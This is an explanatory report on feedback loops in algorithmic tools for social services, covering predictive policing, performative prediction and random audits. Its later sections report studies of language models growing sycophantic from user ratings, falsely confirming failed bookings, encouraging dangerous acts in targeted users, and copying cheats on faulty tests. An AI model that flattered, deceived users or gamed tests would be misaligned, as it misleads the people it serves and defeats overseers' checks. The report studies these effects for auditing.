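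An outcome loop also requires someone to reuse the changed outcomes for training or testing. Wisconsin's education department did this with a dropout warning system that ran from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, schools received a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 inputs, and the department updated the models every year with data on earlier pupils. If a warning led teachers to help a pupil who then graduated, a later model could learn to rate similar pupils as low risk.

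People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. A jobseeker who hears that certificates raise her score might take a useful course that improves her real prospects, or she might collect certificates that teach her nothing and improve only her record. The tool's data may not distinguish these two cases.

Several loops can operate at once, and some reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users, where people left if none of their recommendations interested them. This sampling loop cut one group from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and a feature loop removed the error because users' clicks provided accurate new data. A loop in a social service could reduce bias in the same way, but only if the new records are more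 accurate than the old ones.

### How the benefits office more than doubles its attention to one group

Suppose the benefits office can carry out 1,200 investigations a year and divides them between the groups in proportion to the errors it found the year before. It found 80 in group A and 40 in group B, so A again gets 800 investigations and B gets 400. The true error rate is 10% in both groups, so the office finds another 80 and 40 errors. Apart from chance variation, the split stays the same every year, and B's applicants remain twice as likely as A's to be investigated.

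The gap would grow under a slightly different rule, where the office counts unexamined applications as correct and each year moves 100 investigations to the group with the higher recorded error rate.

| | Investigations, A and B | Errors found, A and B | Recorded error rates, A and B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 and 400 | 80 and 40 | 1% and 2% | 2 |
| After one year | 700 and 500 | 70 and 50 | 0.875% and 2.5% | 2.9 |
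| After three years | 500 and 700 | 50 and 70 | 0.625% and 3.5% | 5.6 |
| After five years | 300 and 900 | 30 and 90 | 0.375% and 4.5% | 12 |

After five years, the records show a twelvefold gap between groups A and B, which make errors equally often. The office investigates 45% of B's applications and 3.75% of A's. It can't detect the problem from its overall results, because it still finds 120 errors in 1,200 investigations every year.

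Comparing error rates per investigation would reveal the problem here, since the rate stays at 10% in both groups. This comparison works only because the office picks cases at random within each group rather than on suspicion.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Researchers have studied this kind of loop closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol. One such system, PredPol, treated crimes like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the predicted chance of more in the same area. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave it past police records and compared the areas it chose with estimates, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. In the simulation, the software repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. Deman reports that it targeted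 Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at comparable rates.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this result with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in one neighbourhood, and each black ball for a recorded crime in another. The model repeats three steps every day:

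1. Draw a ball at random and send the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. Let the officer find a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. Put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the benefits office picked cases one at a time in this way, starting with 80 balls for group A and 40 for B, A's share would probably settle between 58% and 75%. The office could not tell from that share that the error rates were equal, however long the process ran.

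If two neighbourhoods' crime rates differ even slightly, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood's share of patrols tends towards 100%.

That result describes the very long run. In the basic urn, the first neighbourhood's records grow roughly in proportion to the second's raised to the power 10/11, so the two stay close for a long time. Starting from equal numbers, the second neighbourhood would need about 30 billion times its original number of records before it received 90% of the patrols. Discarding old records makes this happen much faster. If 1% of records expired every day, as in the researchers' urn simulations, the same shift would take roughly six years, ignoring random variation. An auditor should therefore ask how far back the training data go. Developers may use only recent records to keep a tool up to date,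 but doing so can also make a runaway loop much faster.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. One simulation with the Oakland data divided patrols between the two neighbourhoods with the most records. The neighbourhood with more records should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it received all of them when the urn counted only crimes that officers discovered. If reported crimes carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives it about 60%.

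The researchers correct the data by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If police make 90% of their visits to one of two neighbourhoods, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. When the crime rates are equal, records from both neighbourhoods then accumulate at the same pace, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a user can apply it without seeing the code. The researchers also tested it on PredPol in simulations that each covered a year. The predictions varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct share with it.

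The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. If officers search people more readily in one neighbourhood, its records will still be inflated.

All these results come from simulations. A newer simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), compared three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster on most measures. Bias grew most slowly in a system based on a smoothed map of long-term crime. An audit at release could therefore favour a system that would look worse a few years later.

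Field evidence would have to come from a police force that used such software, and would need patrol logs and a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a victim survey. Real officers may ignore the software or deter crime by being present, and the urn model includes neither effect. Crime patterns also change for other reasons, and these changes would be hard to separate from the effects of the loop in a field study. The Baltimore researchers kept their simulations short to avoid this problem.

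### Performative prediction

In the urn model, patrols change which crimes the police record but not how many occur. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the outcomes themselves. They call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They define two kinds of model:

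- A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest prediction error of all possible models, once each model's effect on the data is taken into account.

One of the paper's examples, about a biased coin, applies equally well to an employment service. Suppose that without a tool, 70% of one type of jobseeker would find work and 30% of another type would. The service gives more help to people with a high predicted chance of finding work. For every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, the person's actual chance rises or falls by 2 points.

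The first model predicts that 70% and 30% will find work. Once the service acts on these predictions, 74% and 26% do. Repeated retraining moves the predictions to 74% and 26%, then to 74.8% and 25.2%, until they settle at 75% and 25%.

The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, but 77% and 23% then find work. Its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when they are more extreme. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, which the model reduces by making the weaker group's prospects worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, call this steering, as opposed to learning.

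Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable model under three conditions:

- The error function is smooth, which means that a small change in the data or the model changes its slope only slightly. The number β limits this change.
- The error function is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, γ.
- The model's influence on the data is weak enough. If ε measures how far the data can move for a given change in the model, ε must be smaller than γ/β.

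Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the employment example the factor is 0.2, so the distance falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model can still be wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point cannot refute the model. An auditor who retrains a tool on recent data and gets the same model back has shown only that the model is stable. The benefits office's split of 800 and 400 is also stable.

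Newer work relaxes the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to a wide range of algorithms that keep learning as data arrive. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences outcomes. The outcomes must contain some part that does not depend on the model (the "stable signal"), and no type of case may disappear from the data. Training must also penalise large predictions enough to damp the loop. In the simplest version,

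new prediction = (signal + influence × old prediction) / (1 + penalty)

With an influence of 1.5, the effect of the old prediction grows by half each round if there is no penalty, and shrinks by a quarter each round if the penalty is 1.

Even when retraining converges, it can treat groups unequally, because a model's influence can differ between them. Suppose groups A and B both have a signal of 1 and the penalty is 1, but the influence is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, perhaps because staff act more readily on B's scores. By Hardt's formula, the predictions settle at 1 / (2 − 0.5), or about 0.67, for A and at 1 / (2 − 1.5), or 2, for B. Retraining has created a threefold gap between groups with the same signal.

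The benefits office does not even meet Hardt's condition about the signal if it counts unexamined applications as correct. A group that nobody investigates would have a recorded error rate of zero, whatever its true rate. Reviewing a random sample of applications would supply the missing signal.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the data behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper illustrates its results with data on jobseekers assigned to training courses with the help of predictions. An employment service that checked its tool only on existing clients could therefore be misled about future ones.

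### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

A tool may appear inaccurate because it prompts help that works. Suppose 40% of a group of pupils would drop out of school without help, and extra teaching would reduce this to 20%. The school helps everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The model predicts 40%, the school helps these pupils, and 20% drop out, so in an accuracy test the model would appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. After the school retrains the model on these results, it predicts 20%, so the school stops the extra teaching and 40% drop out again. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme case in which the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

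This happens partly because the threshold is sharp. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that economists in the 1950s showed a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. If the school increased its help gradually as the predicted risk rose, some prediction between 20% and 40% would come true, though retraining might still fail to find it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, where a warning that a patient will return to hospital leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. Scotland's SPARRA tool estimates people's risk of emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see scores from the third version and might act on them, which could affect the data for the fourth. If a doctor's care kept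 a patient out of hospital, the data would make that patient's risk look lower than it would have been without the care.

A harmful tool can also look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, more of them may die without the treatment, and their deaths will seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, nobody will find out, because they don't receive it.

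van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can remain accurate after release while its use harms patients. They also show that a model may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because it is doing good. An auditor who sees accuracy change, or stay the same, therefore needs to know what help each person received before she can interpret it.

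One solution is to predict what would happen without help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of estimating how long patients would survive without a transplant. Such predictions require data on similar people who did not receive help, or strong assumptions about them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but notes that this leaves the model less to learn from.

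### Finding a loop and breaking it

The auditor can extend the drawing she made when tracing the bias by adding the data used for the next version of the tool. She then draws an arrow from each decision to anything it could change, using the five kinds of loop as a checklist. If an arrow leads back to something the tool uses, she has found a possible loop, and she can check several years of records to see whether the loop operates. At the benefits office, she would see B's recorded error rate rise in step with its share of investigations.

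The office's decision log should also record each case's chance of being selected at the time, because staff can rarely reconstruct it later.

Knowing those chances, the auditor can weight each error by 1 divided by the application's chance of selection. After five years of moving investigations, an application from group A has a 3.75% chance of selection, so each of the 30 errors found there counts as about 26.7, for a total of 800. An application from group B has a 45% chance, so each of the 90 errors found there counts as about 2.2, for a total of 200. These totals match the true numbers of errors, and the twelvefold gap is gone.

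Weights cannot help if a tool sends only the highest-scoring applications to investigators, because those below the threshold had no chance of selection. Revelas, Boldea and Werker argue in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) that insurers who investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent may never learn the true pattern of fraud. They propose a randomised alternative.

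The benefits office could reserve 200 of its 1,200 investigations for a random sample of all 10,000 applications. Every application would then have at least a 2% chance of selection. About 40 of the 200 cases would come from Group B. If 4 of those 40 contained errors, the group's estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 23%.

That range is too wide to show whether B's true rate is slightly above or below A's, but it is narrow enough to reveal the loop. If 16 of the 160 cases from group A contained errors, A's range would be about 6% to 16%, which is incompatible with a twelvefold gap. After five years the office would have about 200 random cases from B, and B's range would narrow to about 7% to 15% if the true rate had not changed. The office could also draw 100 cases from each group every year, which would narrow B's first-year range to about 6% to 17%, but it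 would then have to weight the groups by size to estimate the overall error rate.

If an organisation wants to base a formal guarantee on the sample, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) requires every case to have the same chance of an audit, and the draw as a whole to be unrelated to which cases contain errors. The organisation must also choose the period of evidence before seeing the errors, and set a limit in advance on how much the average error rate can change during that period. The data cannot confirm that this limit is right. The study simulated its audits, so it does not show how real investigators would behave.

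The auditor can also test each new version of the tool on the latest random cases, to check whether a bias correction lasts.

### The cost and ethics of random investigation

Investigating random cases uncovers fewer errors than investigating the tool's picks. Caseworkers acting on suspicion in the earlier example found 320 errors in 1,200 investigations. If the tool does as well, investigating 200 of its picks would uncover about 53 errors, while investigating 200 random cases would uncover about 20. With the random sample, the office would therefore miss about 33 more errors a year and investigate 33 more people with sound applications.

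About 180 of the 200 people in the sample will have done nothing wrong, and the office has no particular reason to suspect any of them. They may have to produce bank statements or receive a home visit mainly so that the office can check its tool. The benefit to other applicants does not fully answer this objection. But the office already investigates people on weak grounds. After five years of the loop, it investigates 810 people in group B with sound applications every year, and a random sample could give it the evidence to stop. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly instead of placing it on people who resemble those investigated before.

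The office can reduce that burden by starting with documents it already holds, continuing to pay benefits during the review, and telling people that a lottery selected them. It should correct underpayments as well as overpayments, so that some people gain from the review. It also has to exclude these investigations from any input that counts past investigations as a sign of risk, because the sample would otherwise create its own feature loop.

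Some investigations are too intrusive to assign at random. For example, an unannounced child protection visit would be hard to justify if nobody had raised a concern about the family. An agency could instead take a random sample of the reports it decided not to pursue and have experienced staff reread the files. This would reveal less than a visit, but it would still test decisions that the agency otherwise never examines.

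A lottery that leaves people without help is even harder to justify. To learn how many dropouts its warnings prevent, a school would need to compare pupils who received extra teaching with similar pupils who did not. It could do this fairly when places are scarce. If 80 pupils have the same predicted risk and there are 50 places, 30 will miss out however the school chooses, and drawing lots would let the school measure what the teaching achieved.

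## How user feedback changes tools built on language models

The feedback loops described so far mostly work through scores and the decisions based on them. A tool built on a language model can also change because people rate its answers, let it store details about them or file the text it writes. These uses affect the tool in four ways, only two of which change a model.

| Route | What changes | How to undo it |
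|---|---|---|
| Developers train the model on users' ratings | The model | Return to an earlier version |
| The tool stores memories and past conversations | The inputs | Clear or switch off the memory |
| Staff file text the model wrote, and the tool later retrieves it | The inputs | Correct the records or keep that text out of searches |
| Developers train on text that earlier models wrote | Later models | Retrain with the original human text |

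Returning to last year's model would not fix a fault in the records, because the old model would read the same records.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning. A reward signal scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If users' ratings are part of the reward, training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

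This probably happened to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

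OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed memory and how the model used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

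The update did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In that trial, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of ratings had helped to train the model, so the trial was poorly suited to exposing a fault in them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

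By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

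### How ratings can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small preference for agreement can grow in training. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a mistaken user earn one reward and all corrections earn another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

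The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.2 more reward than correcting them. With a β of 5, agreement rises to 40%, and with a β of 10 it rises to 65%. A model that initially almost never agrees with mistaken users would hardly change. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

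How much people favour agreeable answers in real ratings is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human judgements about pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 8.6 and 10.6 percentage points in two of the collections, but by only 1.5 points in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

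These averages don't rule out the process that Shapira and colleagues describe, which depends on how people rate answers to users who are wrong. When users made invalid moral claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in one collection, but in another people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. An auditor should therefore ask the supplier for ratings split by whether the user was right. The Meta researchers also did not train models on these judgements, some of which came from paid raters.

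Models trained with an AI judge instead of human raters can still learn to agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting users, even on matters of fact. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small model with instructions that promoted the value, and again with instructions that promoted its opposite. Promoting the values raised inappropriate agreement from 36.9% to 39.9%, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

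### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates what might happen if a developer kept training a model on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 starting prompts in 28 variants of four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

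Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that users could not see, and users gave the model poor ratings if it mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A benefits chatbot could have the same incentive, since an applicant who asks whether her form has arrived cannot see the office's system and would probably rate "yes" highly.

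In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only some users give high ratings when the model encouraged them to do something dangerous. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged their dangerous behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training.

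The experiment shows that a good average result can hide harm to a few people. In a social service, those may be the people who depend most on the tool and are least able to check its answers. The experiment cannot show how often real users would reward bad behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

### Memory and conversation history

Many chatbots store a profile of each user or keep past conversations, and add this material to the prompt. The model stays the same, but its answers can become more agreeable.

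*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without material from those conversations. A memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations affected Llama 4 Scout, but the profiles did not.

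Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. Across 14 models, putting the user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

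When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. These two studies provide some evidence of a broad effect, although one involved only students and the other used artificial profiles.

At the benefits office, the tool's memory could make an applicant's treatment depend on which caseworker opens the file. If a caseworker often asks about undeclared work, the tool may store this and then agree more readily when he suspects the next self-employed applicant of it. An auditor can test for this by submitting the same file and question with several caseworkers' profiles and with none.

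### Machine-written notes in case records

Suppose a social worker visits an older man who mentions that he once left the gas on. A language model drafts the visit note and includes "possible memory problems". The worker has five more visits that day and accepts the draft. Months later, a colleague asks the tool to summarise the file. It retrieves the note and includes "possible memory problems" in its summary, which the colleague copies into a care assessment. The claim now appears in three documents, so a reader could think several people had noticed the same thing.

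Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested part of this process on the records of 300 hospital admissions. They had one model add a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model then summarised the hospital stay from the altered record and included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

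The summaries almost always kept wording that presented a diagnosis as only possible, and standard quality measures showed no detectable change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged only 14 of the additions to be unsupported diagnoses. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

The researchers also added accurate-looking machine summaries to the records, without planting any errors. When these made up half of a record, the rated accuracy of the final summary fell by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale compared with adding the same amount of copied human text or standard filler. This drop is modest, about half the normal variation between two summaries of the same record. Having a model reword human notes did no measurable harm, so the drop came from what the machine summaries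 contained or left out.

This is weak evidence about working services because the records predate language models, and the researchers inserted the machine-written text themselves and did not follow it through repeated rounds. But exposure is already common. According to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 31.5% of US hospitals had introduced generative AI into clinical work, and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. In social care, Rickman found in a paired test that one model left out more of women's health problems than men's. If staff file such summaries and later tools rely on them, the omissions could affect later decisions, but Rickman did not test this.

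A model's answers can also become more uniform when it retrieves its own text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models web pages to answer questions from, then gradually replaced or supplemented the pages with articles based on the models' own answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, a model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one such article could start this, because the models cited their own text disproportionately often. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a commercial firm, and their questions were about things like the best restaurants in a city, whereas many questions about a case file have one right answer. But if a model favours its own text there too, an early mistake in a machine-written note could outweigh a correct note by a person.

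### Copying what the record accepts

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how shared records affect AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. About 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem contained a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. The models did not change during the experiments, so any difference in behaviour came from what the agents read.

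In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted the cheat than afterwards.

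Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and always reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the record also gives agents a working method to copy. Both could apply to case notes. If the benefits office's tool drafts decisions using earlier approved ones as examples, a caseworker's hurried approval of a bad shortcut could spread it. Marking that decision as overturned might not be enough, so removing it from the examples would be safer. Vaid has not tested whether removal stops the spread, and all the experiments used programming tasks.

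### Training later models on machine-written text

Machine-written text can also enter the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next version on that dataset. They then repeated the process. Performance fell, and later versions increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some errors that it would never have made. The researchers call this degradation *model collapse*. It begins with the loss of rare cases and can end with output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

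Chance alone can remove rare cases from training data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the benefits office's notes describes an unusual family arrangement, and a model that reproduces every frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the arrangement is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on the new notes can't learn about it. If each model learns only from the previous one's 1,000 notes, the chance that the arrangement has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

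Keeping original data reduces or prevents the decline in performance. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models in rounds, either replacing the old data with new text each time or adding the new text to it. The models got worse only when the data was replaced. Other researchers had already proved that, for a simple type of model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that proof to show that when new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

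Models can still get worse when data accumulates. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests on pictures of faces, the error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can do worse than one trained only on real data.

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, so researchers could disagree about whether the same result counted as collapse. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers throw away all their old data, which is unrealistic for the largest models, but they accept that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also concludes that collapse is avoidable, and that it depends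 on whether a model learns, directly or through other models, from unstable sources. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that the loss of rare cases falls hardest on marginalised communities and those with little data, because they are more often among those cases.

In medical experiments, He and colleagues trained each generation of models only on the previous generation's output. After four generations, the vocabulary of radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report gives the all-clear despite a dangerous condition, tripled to 40%. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more variety.

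Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies to this design, because the design discarded all the real data. Still, a hospital or benefits office could come closer to these conditions than a large AI developer would. It might fine-tune a tool only on recent notes, most of them drafted by a model, while data protection rules make it delete older files. Before deleting those files, it should find out whether it can lawfully keep a sample of human-written notes for training and testing.

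### Checks a deployer can run

An organisation can run four checks without access to the model's internals. It should start by logging the model version, prompt, memory settings and retrieved documents behind each answer. If an answer has changed since January, an auditor can give the current model January's inputs. If the old answer returns, the inputs caused the change. If the new answer remains, a change in the model is the probable cause. The auditor should repeat each run several times because answers also vary by chance.

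A fixed test set reveals changes that nobody has noticed. The benefits office's set could contain 400 questions in which a caseworker makes a false claim and 400 in which the claim is correct, so that a model that always disagrees would also fail. If the model agrees with 10% of the false claims, chance could move that figure by about 4 points between two versions. The test would therefore probably detect an effect as large as the 7-point average for memory profiles, but could miss the 3-point effect of the judge's instructions. The office should run the test with memory off and on, and keep the questions out of any training data.

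The office should also mark machine-written text in its records, noting who checked it and which statement or document supports each claim. The mark has to stay with the text when someone copies it, and the tool has to be able to read it, or the tool could treat a draft as fact. Staff can then exclude marked passages from searches, trace an error to every document that repeats it, and keep human-written text separate for training.

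Finally, someone should read conversations that nobody rated. Suppose caseworkers have 10,000 conversations with the tool in a year and rate 400 of them, 360 with a thumbs-up. The 90% approval rate covers only the people who chose to respond, and they may have approved of wrong answers. If experts read 200 unrated conversations chosen at random and find that the tool wrongly agreed with the caseworker in 24, the estimated rate is 12%, with a likely range of roughly 8% to 17%.

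A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from a group that makes up 2% of users, such as the group the model learned to target in the simulated therapy sessions. If members of the public use the tool, the office should therefore also read conversations with people who seem especially dependent on it, and report those results separately from the random sample.

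## Evaluating a tool in a social service

An organisation can run every check described so far and still not know whether people are better off than under its previous practice. Suppose the benefits office's tool finds 360 errors in 1,200 investigations, three times as many as random selection would. Caseworkers acting on suspicion might have found 320, so the tool may have added only 40. The office also can't tell from this count how many people with sound claims waited longer for their money, or gave up when an investigator asked for bank statements. To find out, the office has to follow what happens to applicants with the tool and estimate what would have happened without it.

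### Three ways to make the comparison

In a randomised trial, staff use the tool on randomly chosen cases and handle the rest as before. A staged introduction gives the tool to one team after another, ideally in random order, and compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. Regression discontinuity, a method from economics, can evaluate a tool already in service by comparing people who scored just above a threshold with people who scored just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike.

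| Design | What it needs | Where it fails in a small charity or office |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A lottery, many cases, and the same outcome records for both groups | Too few cases, or staff who apply what the tool taught them to the comparison cases |
| Staged introduction | Several teams, and outcome records from before the start | There is only one team, so nobody is waiting |
| Score threshold | A fixed threshold that staff follow, and many people close to it | Few people are near the threshold, or staff often override it |

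Suppose 70% of the benefits office's applicants are paid within a month under the old practice. If a lottery assigns half of the next 10,000 applications to the tool, the two halves could differ by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. In the same trial at a charity with 200 clients, the margin would be about 13 points. A tool that got five more people in every hundred paid on time would be worth having, but the charity's trial would probably miss the improvement.

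The office could assign caseworkers to the tool instead of applications, so that nobody handles both kinds of case. But some caseworkers are faster than others, which makes each one's cases resemble each other and reduces what the trial can reveal. The usual correction is

effective number of cases = cases / (1 + (cases per worker − 1) × ICC)

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between workers. With 20 caseworkers, 500 applications each and an ICC of just 0.01, the 10,000 applications are worth about 1,670, and the margin grows from 1.8 points to 4.5.

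A staged introduction separates the tool's effect from other changes. If on-time payment rises from 70% to 76% in teams with the tool and from 70% to 73% in teams still waiting for it, the tool's effect is about 3 points. A before-and-after comparison of only the teams with the tool would put the effect at 6 points. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check had no waiting group.

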